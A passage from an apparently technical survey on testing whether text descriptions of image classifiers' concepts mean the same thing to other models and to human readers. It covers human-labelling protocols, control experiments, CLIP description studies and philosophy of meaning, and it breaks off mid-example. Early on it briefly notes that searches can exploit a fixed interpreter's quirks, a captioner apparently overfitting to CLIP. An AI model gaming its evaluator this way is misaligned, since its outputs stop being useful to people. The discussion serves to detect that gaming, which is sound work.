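The kind of improvement available also matters. ClipCap's captions were vague, so mentioning colours was an easy way to help both CLIP and people. Once a caption includes the obvious details, further gains may have to come from oddities of the reader. When Dessì and colleagues trained a captioner on images that were more alike, its captions became slightly less useful for finding images in one of two other collections. They suspect the captioner had begun to overfit to CLIP. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has varied all of these conditions separately.

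L3 fixes its interpreter before the search begins and draws its candidate sentences from a model that learned from true descriptions. This makes it less risky than a system that trains the describer and the interpreter together on classification accuracy. But a search can still exploit a fixed interpreter's odd readings, so L3's descriptions also need a human test.

### A procedure for human readers

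Readers should get the same inputs as a target model: the description, one image and a fixed question. They should see the class name, the support images or a rival text only if the source interpreter used them when labelling. Anyone who helped build the classifier shouldn't be a reader, because they know the intended concept.

Each person should see only one description of a given concept. Someone who has just labelled photographs using "a striped animal" may keep looking for stripes when the next description is "an animal on grass".

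Practice items should use other concepts with clear descriptions written by people. Researchers can tell readers whether their practice answers were right, to teach them the task. Researchers should give no feedback during the test, because every correction would act as a labelled example of the concept.

A few very easy items can identify people who aren't paying attention. In the video-frame experiment, Dessì and colleagues mixed five into each set of questions and excluded anyone who got more than one wrong. They also replaced six people with unusually low scores on the human captions. This probably raised the 54.3% a little, because low scores can come from hard captions as well as from carelessness. It's better to exclude people based only on separate items, with a rule set in advance.

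Several people should label each image, since careful readers can differ widely. When three of the researchers tried the video-frame task themselves, they scored 52%, 56% and 76%. With only one answer per caption, you can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from an unclear caption or an unusual reader. Tang and colleagues and Fried and colleagues both collected three answers per item, and five would give a better estimate of how much readers agree.

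The main score should be the average fidelity of individual readers, not the fidelity of their majority vote, which would overstate how well one person understands the description. If five readers each match the classifier on 80% of images and make independent mistakes, their majority matches it on 94%.

Agreement among the readers shows how high the score could be. Suppose five people label 200 images, with these invented results:

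| Vote | Images | Most readers a classifier can match | Agreement between two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 40 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 to 2 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| All images | 200 | 92% | 86% |

No classifier could average more than 92% fidelity with these readers, because it can't agree with both sides of a split vote. A typical reader in the classifier's place would average 86%. If the readers match the classifier on 84% of the images, there is little sign of a private meaning, but if they match it on only 65%, their disagreement with each other can't explain the result.

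Readers also need an "unclear" option. In the video-frame experiment, people had to choose one frame even if the caption fitted all ten or none, so their 12.8% includes many guesses. But a classifier always gives a label, so a reader who chooses "unclear" should then add a best guess. Suppose a reader gives clear answers for 150 of 200 images and matches the classifier on 141, then guesses on the other 50 and matches 27. The overall fidelity is 84%, but it is more useful to know that the description works very well on three quarters of the images and hardly at all on the rest. Readers who choose "unclear" can also be asked whether the problem was the wording or the picture, since difficulty with a blurred photograph isn't evidence about the description.

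### Why a rating is not enough

Asking people whether a description sounds sensible doesn't show which images they would accept, though it would be much quicker. Raters would probably give "a striped animal" a high score even if the source interpreter reads it as "on grass", and they might object to "an animal on grass" even if it states the classifier's rule correctly.

The experiments with captions show that a caption's ratings may not match how well it helps people choose the right image. "Mike has a hat" was fluent and true but didn't help people choose. After discriminative fine-tuning, one caption wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, yet its mention of a pink nose led people to the right image. Similarity to human captions is no better a guide to usefulness. After retraining, the score of captions for Conceptual Captions on CIDEr, a standard measure of this similarity, fell from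 87.22 to 55.26, while people's success with them rose by 11 points.

Fried and colleagues asked people to choose an image from each caption and rate the caption's fluency from 1 to 5. The rating can help explain a low score. If readers fail with a description they found garbled, the wording is the likely cause, but if they found it natural, the source interpreter may be using words differently than people do.

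## Controls that separate a difference in meaning from other causes

If a target interpreter reproduces only 62% of a classifier's labels, it may understand the description differently from the source. It may also answer "no" too often or be unable to detect the feature, or the description may be too vague for anyone to apply. It makes sense to check the target's weaknesses first, because a low score is not evidence about the description until they are ruled out.

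### Can the target see the feature?

The control for this is a reference description. Someone who knows the concept writes it, and other people confirm that they can label images correctly from it. The target then labels the probe images again, answering the same question but using the reference instead of the classifier's description. If it scores 60% with the classifier's description and 90% with "an animal with stripes on its coat", it can detect stripes, so the problem is the wording. If it scores 60% with both, the test provides little evidence about the classifier's description. Andreas and colleagues in effect ran this control on L3's own interpreter when they gave it the true descriptions, and it still mislabelled 22% of the images.

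Researchers should compare the target's new labels with both people's labels and the classifier's, because the two comparisons can give different results. Agreement with people (accuracy) shows whether the target can recognize stripes, and agreement with the classifier (fidelity) shows whether the reference describes what the classifier does.

The target has to read the reference on the probe images themselves, because a change of style can remove the described feature. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models describe strawberries as red, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing.

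The pattern of errors matters too. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that learn concepts from a vision-language model's labels. They argue that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, while consistent ones, such as always reporting "clouds" along with "sky", distort the concept. Similarly, a target that gets 15% of the reference labels wrong may be making scattered mistakes or missing every animal in deep shade. If it is missing the shaded animals, its disagreements about them shouldn't count against the description.

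### Is the target answering on the right scale?

A target that accepts only 5% of a balanced probe set under both texts probably has a bad cut-off or misunderstands the question. Researchers can reset the cut-off on separate images of other concepts, or try a second wording of the question that they chose in advance. If fidelity then rises from 55% to 85%, the target had already understood the description.

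### Do people disagree as well?

If the target can detect the feature and its answers are on the right scale, the description may be vague. It probably is if people who use the description to label the images disagree with one another about as often as the target disagrees with the classifier.

Missing context is harder to detect, because people may all make the same wrong guess. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "boxer", which could be a dog or an athlete. It also describes a language model that listed "webbed feet" as a feature of Peking duck, a class in a collection of food photographs. One control is to add the context and see whether the score rises. The researchers put a general term such as "food" or "breed" before each class name. With the term "land use", CLIP's accuracy on satellite images rose from 40.8% to 48.9%.

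They also tried the wrong terms. On the satellite images, "food" gave 47.8%, nearly as good as "land use". On bird photographs, "land use" did slightly better than "bird". The right term was clearly the best only for food and pets. So a higher score after adding context doesn't prove that context was missing, and researchers should add irrelevant context for comparison.

If people agree with one another, and the target does well with the reference but badly with the description, a private meaning is the most likely explanation. This is reasoning by elimination, so it is only as reliable as the earlier controls. Testing the source can provide more direct evidence.

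### Changing the words for the source

The source's own labels should depend on what the description means. To check, researchers replace the text and compare the source's new labels with its old ones, image by image:

| Replacement | Example for "a red circle above a green square" | What should happen to the source's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "a green square with a red circle over it" | Almost no change |
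| Same words, different order | "a green square above a red circle" | Many changes |
| Description of another concept | "a blue cross to the left of an ellipse" | Many changes |
| Random words | "foot loud" | Many changes |
| Class name alone | the name, if the prompt contains one | Some changes, if the description adds anything |

Shuffling words is a weak test when their order hardly matters. A person could still use the shuffled description "animal striped a". Roth and colleagues note that models like CLIP may treat a sentence largely as a bag of words. Ignoring word order would be a serious misreading of "a red circle above a green square", because the reversed sentence describes different pictures. Shuffling the letters is better if the aim is to remove the content altogether.

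People need to check a paraphrase, since a small change in wording can change the meaning. If people label the images the same way with both versions but the source doesn't, the source is responding to something in the particular words. The search may have chosen those words because the source responds to them this way.

Random text should also go through the same search as the description. If the classifier chose its description from 1,000 candidates, the fair comparison is the best of 1,000 random strings on the same support set. Comparison with a single random string would make almost any selected text look meaningful.

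### Random words that work as well as descriptions

Experiments with CLIP show why these controls are necessary. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) had GPT-3 list features of each class and added each feature to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". They used CLIP to score the image against each version and averaged the scores. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.5% to 63.0%, which seemed to show that CLIP was using the features.

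Roth and colleagues first put "A photo of a" into both sets of prompts, and the gain on ImageNet shrank to 1.1 points. They then replaced the features with random words and characters. Their method, WaffleCLIP, uses 30 random strings for every class, with the number and length of the words based on the class names. These are the average accuracies on eight datasets:

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
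|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptions drawn at random | 56.8% |
| GPT-3's descriptions swapped between classes | 55.0% |

The random strings helped as much as the descriptions, probably because averaging many versions of a prompt gives a steadier estimate of what the class name means to CLIP. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, the random strings raised accuracy from 66.0% to 67.3%, while the descriptions lowered it to 65.1%.

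But the last row of the table shows that the content sometimes matters. CLIP did worse with another class's descriptions than with none, and most of the harm came from some of the datasets. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 43.3% to 33.6%, though with large variation between runs, while accuracy on birds didn't change. So swapping descriptions can show that their content affects accuracy in some domains but not others.

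GPT-3's descriptions still changed many more of plain CLIP's predictions than the random strings did, some for the better and some for the worse. Random strings and general terms together gave 59.5% accuracy, and adding the descriptions raised it to 60.2%. Roth and colleagues doubt that meaning explains this and think the descriptions may work mainly as a more structured kind of noise.

### What remains without the class name

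Accuracy with these prompts depends mostly on the class name. When Gare and colleagues removed it, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* reports the same imbalance. In its 2023 experiments, changing the adjectives in descriptions lowered accuracy by at most 4.1 points, but removing the class names lowered it by up to 40.5.

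That doesn't make the descriptions empty. Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, swapped descriptions between 200 bird species, with and without the names. They used Menon and Vondrick's method and their own classifier, PEEB, which matches twelve parts of the bird with twelve short texts and never receives a name:

| | Menon and Vondrick, with names | Menon and Vondrick, without names | PEEB |
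|---|---|---|---|
| Right descriptions | 53.8% | 5.9% | 64.3% |
| Swapped descriptions | 52.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy. The swap made hardly any difference when the prompt included names. Without names, it reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, so the descriptions had carried a little information, but its effect was hidden when names were present.

PEEB's output clearly depends on its descriptions, but may not depend on what they mean in English. PEEB was trained on about 11,000 bird species, each with its own description, and this test held back only the test photographs, not the species. PEEB could have learned each description as a code for its species. A paraphrase control would help test this, because a model that uses the meaning of "rusty throat" should also work with "reddish-brown throat".

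Pham and colleagues tested a kind of paraphrase by replacing common names with scientific ones, such as *Passerina ciris* for the painted bunting. The accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method fell from 53.8% to 7.7%. Many people would fail in the same way, so the drop is stronger evidence of limits in CLIP's vocabulary than of a private meaning.

### Evidence that the content can help

One reply to WaffleCLIP is that GPT-3's descriptions were badly chosen. "Has feathers" is true of a sparrow but doesn't distinguish it from a parrot. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, therefore used labelled images to select better ones. For each new image, CLIP shortlists three classes by name. The method then selects descriptions that score higher for one of these classes than for the other two on the labelled images.

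Using only the descriptions for the final choice, they obtained these accuracies:

| | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| The language model's assignment | 11.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Selected descriptions | 50.1% | 41.5% | 51.5% |

The gap is less dramatic than it looks, because CLIP only had to choose among three shortlisted classes when using the selected descriptions. The random assignments scored about what guessing among all the classes would give. Still, guessing from a shortlist of three can't exceed 33% on average, so the selected descriptions did help CLIP.

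They may not have helped through their ordinary meaning, since the method chose them by CLIP's scores. In a related test that also used each class name once, Ma and colleagues selected from a pool labelled "Random". On flowers, this pool gave 66.1%, and a pool of GPT-3's descriptions gave 66.4%. On satellite images, the random pool gave only 40.8%, compared with 49.9% for the GPT-3 pool. Selection can apparently find useful texts even when the pool's content is poor, but good content still helps in some domains.

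Gare and colleagues also used images to select descriptions, but without a shortlist. Choosing five descriptions per class from GPT-3's pool raised accuracy without class names from 15.5% to 19.4%, and choosing from a larger pool of attributes raised it to 23.8%. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) likewise reports much higher accuracy from descriptions alone, partly because its descriptions share fewer features with those of similar classes.

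*Beyond Accuracy: Metrics that Uncover What Makes a 'Good' Visual Descriptor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests descriptions with the class names removed. It represents each image by its CLIP scores on all the descriptions, then compares the image's nearest neighbours with those found by DINOv2, a vision model. Real descriptions matched DINOv2's neighbours better than random ones did, even when both gave similar accuracy with class names included. This suggests that the descriptions' content captures some visual structure, but a person might still read the same words differently from CLIP.

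These studies are compatible with WaffleCLIP, since descriptions can contain usable information and still add almost nothing when the prompt already includes the class name.

### Random words as attributes

A classifier without class names can also use random words, if it has enough of them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for a list of attributes. For 200 bird species, 512 random words or short strings of words did as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. With 64, the random words did much worse.

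The explanation is mostly geometry. Suppose CLIP turns an image into a vector $v$ with $D$ numbers, and the rows of a matrix $T$ are the vectors of $K$ texts. Leaving aside the scaling, the image's scores are

$$s=Tv$$

A linear classifier with weights $W$ then computes $Ws=(WT)v$. If $T$ has $D$ independent rows, $W$ can be chosen to make $WT$ equal to any linear classifier on the original image vector. This only requires the words' vectors to point in enough independent directions, which random words do well. In Yan and colleagues' main set-up, $D$ is 512.

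Yan and colleagues' third list contained phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". A long list of these phrases did worse than random words because their vectors were too similar, but a short list did better because the phrases were about birds. A short list therefore tests content better than a long one. Their own method, which searches for useful attributes, reached 60.3% accuracy on the 200 species with only 32 attributes.

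Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a stronger version under simplifying assumptions. If the image vectors occupy only $m$ dimensions of a larger space, $m$ random directions are enough to recover the vectors exactly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes a hierarchical design to limit the problem, but with random concepts the design still reached 75% accuracy on a ten-class dataset.

A classifier that uses one description avoids this problem because a single score can't store a whole image vector. LaBo is exposed to it because it uses a weighted mixture of up to 50,000 phrases. The random-word control for a system like LaBo should keep the number of phrases the same and retrain the weights.

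### The descriptions that each model prefers

Another way to find out what a description means to a model is to let the model's scores shape the text. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, did this with a method called EX2. They asked the language model Mistral-7B 25 questions about each class and rewarded it for answers that matched photographs of the class. For a description $d$ and the photographs $D_c$ of class $c$, the reward was

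$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\tau\cos\big(I(x),T(d)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $I$ and $T$ are the image and text encoders, and $\tau$ is a constant. The KL term measures how far the retrained language model has moved from the original, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the text readable, so EX2 yields sentences that one can sort by content, unlike the nonsense strings from PEZ's gradient search.

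Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tried seven CLIP-style models on six datasets. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the resulting descriptions classified images better than 80 standard templates. They then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions, and its sorting matched a manual check 86% to 88% of the time.

Many descriptions were spurious, meaning they gave no information about the class. One example is "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. In 10 of the 33 successful cases, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative. In another 16, the spurious descriptions alone considerably improved accuracy.

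Informative descriptions often mentioned things that a photograph doesn't show, such as the continent where a bird lives. There were 19 cases in which the informative descriptions alone improved accuracy. In 15 of these, non-visual descriptions were either the main cause or contributed considerably. The results for CLIP on flowers are striking:

| Descriptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 standard templates | 63.3% |
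| Spurious only | 72.2% |
| Informative and visual | 66.9% |
| Informative but non-visual | 73.5% |

Part of the difference may come from averaging, since each flower had about five visual descriptions, nine non-visual ones and eleven spurious ones. The descriptions also usually included the flower's name. But the spurious descriptions outperformed a larger set of templates, so the number of prompts can't explain the whole difference.

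The wording that suited each model also differed. On flowers, CLIP's descriptions more often mentioned the plant's family and size, while those for ALIGN, a similar model from other developers, more often mentioned its parts and colours. With another model, SigLIP, the descriptions of Chihuahuas gradually turned into personal stories about a dog called Huey who had died. Adding "Click to enlarge." to a plain template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs by 1.0 point and lowered CLIP's by 0.3.

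Exchanging the descriptions between CLIP and ALIGN amounts to a small transfer test:

| Model and images | Standard templates | Its own descriptions | The other model's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, flowers | 63.3% | 73.7% | 69.8% |
| ALIGN, flowers | 59.4% | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| CLIP, birds | 51.5% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| ALIGN, birds | 36.8% | 39.7% | 37.5% |

Each model did best with its own descriptions. When the models exchanged descriptions, they kept about 60% of their gain over the templates on flowers, but only 8% to 22% on birds. The bird percentages are rough because the original gains were only two or three points.

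Esfandiarpoor and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is unstable and its output should be interpreted cautiously. EX2 also shows which texts a model scores highly, not how it would interpret a particular description. Even so, a description can be fluent, score highly and contain nothing a reader could use.

### An invented diagnosis

Suppose a classifier separates striped animals from plain ones, and its description is "a fenced animal". All the numbers in this example are invented. A fresh run of the source interpreter matches 92% of the classifier's recorded labels on a balanced probe set. A target gets these results:

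| Text given to the target | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| The description, "a fenced animal" | 62% |
| A reference description, "an animal with stripes" | 85% |
| The description with its letters scrambled | 55% |

The reference score shows that the target can see stripes and that its cut-off and question work reasonably well. The scrambled text shows what the target achieves without any useful words. The description therefore recovers

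$$\frac{62-55}{85-55}\approx 23\%$$

of the improvement that the reference makes possible. This ratio is an illustration, not an established measure. It becomes unstable when the reference and the scrambled text have similar scores. With 200 images, even the 7-point difference in the numerator has a margin of nearly 10 points if one ignores the pairing of answers to the same image.

Next, five people label the images from the description. They agree with one another on 90% of the images, so the description isn't vague, but they agree with the classifier on only 60% because they look for fences.

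Finally, the source receives two new texts. Its fidelity falls from 92% to 58% with "an animal behind a fence", which people treat as equivalent to the original, but is 90% with "an animal with stripes". Apparently the source, unlike the other readers, uses "fenced" to mean something like "striped".

If the source had stayed at 92% when the letters were scrambled, its labels would have to come from something other than the description, perhaps a class name left in the prompt.

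### Common patterns and their likeliest causes

Several causes can occur together, so the table gives the first explanation to check:

| Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| With the reference, the target disagrees with people's labels even after recalibration | The target can't see the feature in these images |
| With the reference, the target agrees with people but not with the classifier | The classifier follows a different rule from the one in the reference |
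| The target gives nearly everything the same label, but improves after recalibration or a new question | The cut-off or answer format was wrong |
| The target does well with the reference, but people disagree with one another about the description | The description is vague |
| Relevant context raises the score and irrelevant context doesn't | The description relies on unstated context |
| The target and people agree with one another but not with the source, and a paraphrase changes the source's labels | The description has a private meaning for the source |
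| The source gives almost the same labels with random words or another concept's description | The description does little work, and something else determines the labels |
| The target does equally well with the class name alone | The name accounts for the apparent transfer |
| Target and source agree with the description and its paraphrase, but not with scrambled text | The interpreters probably share a reading of the description |

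## What agreement between interpreters shows

A target interpreter that passes the test has used the description to label new images much as the source did. A shared meaning would explain this, but so would a bias both interpreters picked up from similar training data, or a probe set that was too easy. A pass is good evidence of shared meaning only if descriptions without a shared meaning rarely pass.

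### How much a pass should count

Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the source and the target read a description the same way. Let $s$ be the chance that a shared description passes, and $u$ the chance that an unshared one does. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a pass:

$$P(\text{shared}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)u}$$

In this invented example, $p$ is 50% and $s$ is 90%, because noise or a bad cut-off can make even a shared description fail. The rest depends on $u$:

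| Unshared descriptions that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

If the target is unrelated to the source, $u$ might be 10%, and a pass raises confidence from 50% to 90%. A closely related target may have learned the same odd associations and pass 60% of unshared descriptions, so a pass raises confidence only to 60%. A failure by a closely related target is more informative than a pass, since it lowers confidence from 50% to 20%.

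The probe photographs affect $u$ as much as the choice of target does. If nearly all of them pair stripes with grass, "a striped animal" would meet almost any sensible pass mark, even if the source interprets it as "on grass".

The starting probability also matters. For a nonsense string found by gradient search, 10% may be a fairer guess than 50%. A pass then raises confidence to 50% if $u$ is 10%, but only to 14% if $u$ is 60%.

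A second target can raise confidence that a description is shared by a lot or by very little. If two targets make unrelated mistakes and $u$ is 10% for each, passing both raises confidence from 50% to 99%. But suppose the second target learned from the same data as the first, and that 95% of the shared descriptions that passed the first target also pass the second, along with 80% of the unshared ones. Passing the second target then raises confidence only from 90% to 91%.

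Researchers can estimate $u$ by collecting descriptions that people clearly read differently from the source, and counting how many the target passes. If it passes 4 out of 40, the estimate is 10%, but the Agresti-Coull interval runs from about 3.5% to 24%. Confidence after a pass could then be from 79% to 96%. Even this range may be too optimistic, because the collection leaves out descriptions that people misread in the same way as the source.

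The formula also assumes that two interpreters either share a meaning completely or don't share it at all. But they can agree on whether "striped" applies to zebras and tigers and disagree about tabby cats, so the calculation works best for a specific claim, such as "both interpreters read this description the same way for photographs of large mammals".

### Reasoning passed between language models

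An experiment with text shows that agreement can rise without a similar rise in accuracy. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to other models and checked whether they reached the same answer. They used five reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. Another model, o4-mini, first deleted any sentence from the reasoning that stated the answer. The receiving model then got the problem, with the remaining text in place of its own reasoning. The experiment used no images, so its results are only indirect evidence about visual descriptions.

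In one task of 100 medical calculations, each based on a patient's notes, giving the models the same reasoning raised their average agreement from 25% to 66%. Some of this increase may have come from more consistent answers by each model. When a model worked from its own reasoning, its answers to the same question matched only 20% to about 50% of the time, and reusing the same reasoning would probably have raised that figure.

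The other task is closer to learning a concept from a support set. The models were given five pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write the instruction that connected them, such as "find the shortest item and return its character count". Agreement, scored by how similar the models' wording was, rose from 54% to 62%. These scores aren't comparable with the share of identical medical answers. The 62% comes from reasoning that several models built together. Some models proposed candidates for the next sentence, and another chose the one that was most predictable to it.

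Accuracy on the medical questions rose much less than agreement. It averaged 29% without any reasoning and at most 40% with shared reasoning. Both models can therefore have been right in at most 40% of the comparisons, so they must have given the same wrong answer in at least 26%.

The models' shared mistakes are evidence that the text influenced them. For example, gpt-oss-20b answered 45% of the medical questions correctly without any reasoning, but only 24% when given reasoning from the smallest of the five models, so it evidently followed the text even when it would have done better without it. Similarly, a target interpreter that repeats a classifier's mistakes has probably understood the description as the classifier does, but its agreement doesn't make the classifier's rule correct.

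Further training produced the same split between agreement and accuracy. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their reasoning to the original five:

| Author of the reasoning | Agreement between readers | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 11% | 30% |
| The same model, after training | 39% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before training | 25% | 25% |
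| The same model, after training | 46% | 44% |

The first model's reasoning became much better at leading readers to the same answer, but no better at leading them to the right one.

Pal and colleagues warn that agreement between models may not carry over to people if the models share a bias towards a particular explanation. This is a realistic concern for their experiment because at least three of the five models belong to the Qwen family or build on it. They didn't measure how much of the agreement came from shared bias.

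Their study of human readers is too small to settle the question. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four configurations of models, and reasoning that produced more agreement between models tended to get better ratings. A trend across four configurations could easily be a coincidence. The participants also only judged how clear the reasoning was and didn't use it to answer the medical questions, partly because many lacked the expertise, so we don't know whether they would have reached the same answers as the models.

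### Labels for features inside language models

Short descriptions of what happens inside one model can also hold for other models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label the features with short texts, but they usually have to start again for every new model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one set of features for four small language models from different families and tested whether a label that fits a feature in one model also fits it in the others.

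Each label received a clarity score, with 1 as the best. Among labels that reached at least 0.9 within a model, the average was 0.979. For the transfer test, labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model were scored on all of the models. The averages were 0.850 for one way of choosing the labels and 0.894 for another. Part of this drop would occur even without any real difference between the models, because labels selected for a high score usually do a little worse on another test. Only 17% to 30% of the features had a label good enough to include.

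This result is encouraging, but the models never read the labels. Ognev and colleagues compared the labels with the features' activity, and training had already encouraged all four models to use the same features for the same text. Image interpreters trained separately have not been trained to share features in this way. The result shows that one label can fit similar features in several models, but not that the models would interpret the label in the same way.

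### The same labels can hide different senses

Two interpreters can agree on every image and still understand a description in different senses. "A triangle with three equal sides" and "a triangle with three equal angles" differ in meaning but describe exactly the same triangles. If one interpreter compares the sides and the other compares the angles, they will agree on every accurate drawing.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took this problem much further. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his example of a linguist who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. Testing a description is very similar, since the evidence in both cases consists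 of words, scenes and yes-or-no answers.

But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so "undetached rabbit part" fits all of the speaker's answers as well as "rabbit" does. The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would not by itself rule out parts, because the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

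Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never proves a scientific theory either, and we don't conclude from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of the physical world, it settles the facts about trees but still leaves several translations open. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats this indeterminacy as a matter of degree and suggests that the degree is probably not very high.

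These two problems affect a classifier differently. An interpreter that reads "a striped animal" as "an animal on grass" can mislabel images, so testing it on more images can reveal the misreading. Reading the phrase as "an undetached part of a striped animal" can't produce a wrong yes-or-no label, so no image can reveal it. That reading would matter only if someone used the description for another task, such as counting the animals in a picture.

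### Misunderstanding a word or making a mistake

Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, asked what makes it true that someone means one thing by a word and not another. His example, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), is a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. We assume that this person means addition by "plus". A sceptic suggests that they mean "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit both rules, just as Goodman's emeralds fit both "green" and "grue".

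Stating the rule more fully would probably help rule out the strange reading in practice. A description could say "a striped animal, meaning one with bands of contrasting colour on its coat, whatever the background". But an interpreter could also read "bands" or "background" in an unusual way, so the fuller description doesn't answer the sceptic.

Another reply is that a word's meaning consists in how someone is disposed to use it. Kripke objects that people's dispositions are finite, since nobody could add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. This is less of a problem for an image model with a fixed input size and fixed settings, because it accepts a finite number of images and would give a definite answer for each, even though nobody could check them all.

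His objection about errors also applies to models. Someone who always forgets to carry when adding will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If this person's habits define what "+" means to them, then 28 is the right answer. Similarly, if a source interpreter's labels define what "striped" means for it, it can never apply the word wrongly. We need a standard from outside the interpreter to call any of its labels mistakes.

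Kripke himself proposes agreement with a community as such a standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can judge that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word matches ours often enough and any mistakes aren't bizarre. This resembles a transfer test with human readers, which also considers which mistakes an interpreter makes. Critics argue that the proposal undermines itself, because if there are no facts about what anyone means, it is hard to see how there could be facts about whether anyone follows the community's standard.

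Donald Davidson discussed a related difficulty. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" may use the word to mean green, or may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between these two accounts. He thought we should choose the one that makes the speaker's behaviour as a whole easier to understand, and then apply it consistently.

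The same question arises if a source labels a plain animal on grass as "a striped animal". It may take "striped" to mean "on grass", or it may understand the word normally and mistake blades of grass for stripes. A reference description can make one explanation more plausible. If the source labels the same images correctly when given "an animal with bands on its coat", poor vision does not easily explain its earlier mistakes. Anyone who still blamed poor vision would have to explain why the source's vision depends on the wording.

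Davidson also answers the complaint that labels are only outward evidence of meaning. When we interpret a stranger, we too have only their behaviour and the circumstances to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he thought of meanings as patterns in behaviour as a whole, not as separate objects hidden behind it. Several interpretations may fit the same pattern. He compares them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, whose differences give us no reason to doubt that temperature is real.

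This reply supports using public evidence, but it requires much more evidence than one description can supply. Davidson's interpreter checks a word in many sentences. Researchers could likewise test "striped" in "a striped shirt", "an animal without stripes" and "a striped animal indoors". If an interpreter reads "striped" as "on grass", testing "a striped shirt" will probably reveal the mistake.

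Davidson's method starts from the "principle of charity", the assumption that a speaker is rational and mostly shares our beliefs about the world. This is reasonable for a person watching the same rabbit, but applying it to an image model assumes part of what the test is supposed to find out. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that even for people, the evidence Davidson allows is too limited to achieve his goal.

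### Sharing enough for a particular use

People can still translate books and follow instructions despite these philosophical problems, and Quine never claimed otherwise. In passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he calls choosing a way to translate a matter of "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". A good manual makes conversation smooth and other people's reactions easier to predict.

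We can judge descriptions by the same standard and ask whether interpreters share enough for a stated use. A researcher might claim that adult English speakers match the classifier on at least 85% of daylight photographs of mammals, for every combination of stripes and background. Someone else can check this without solving the gavagai problem. The required level of agreement can depend on the purpose. For sorting holiday photographs, 85% may be enough, but someone investigating whether the classifier relies on backgrounds may need much closer agreement on the few images that show stripes without grass or grass without stripes.

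The case against calling this "meaning" is that people do more with words than sort pictures. Someone who understands "a striped animal" also knows that a zebra keeps its stripes in the dark and that shaving a tiger's leg doesn't make it a different animal. A model that only scores images against text may be unable to draw either inference, even if its labels are perfect. The word "meaning" also doesn't specify the conditions of the test, so a reader may assume that the result covers drawings, night photographs and other languages when nobody has tested them.

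A good compromise is to report which interpretation was shared, by whom and on which images. "These five people and two unrelated models interpreted the description the same way on this probe set" is a narrower claim than "the description has a shared meaning", but the next user knows from it what to expect.

### A shared description can still be unfaithful

Agreement about a description doesn't show that the description gives the real reason for a classifier's labels. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what drives the system's decisions. Faithfulness differs from fidelity, because an unfaithful description can have high fidelity if two features nearly always occur together.

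Suppose a classifier looks for grass, and someone later describes it as recognising "a striped animal". People and other models all read these words normally. Here are some invented results:

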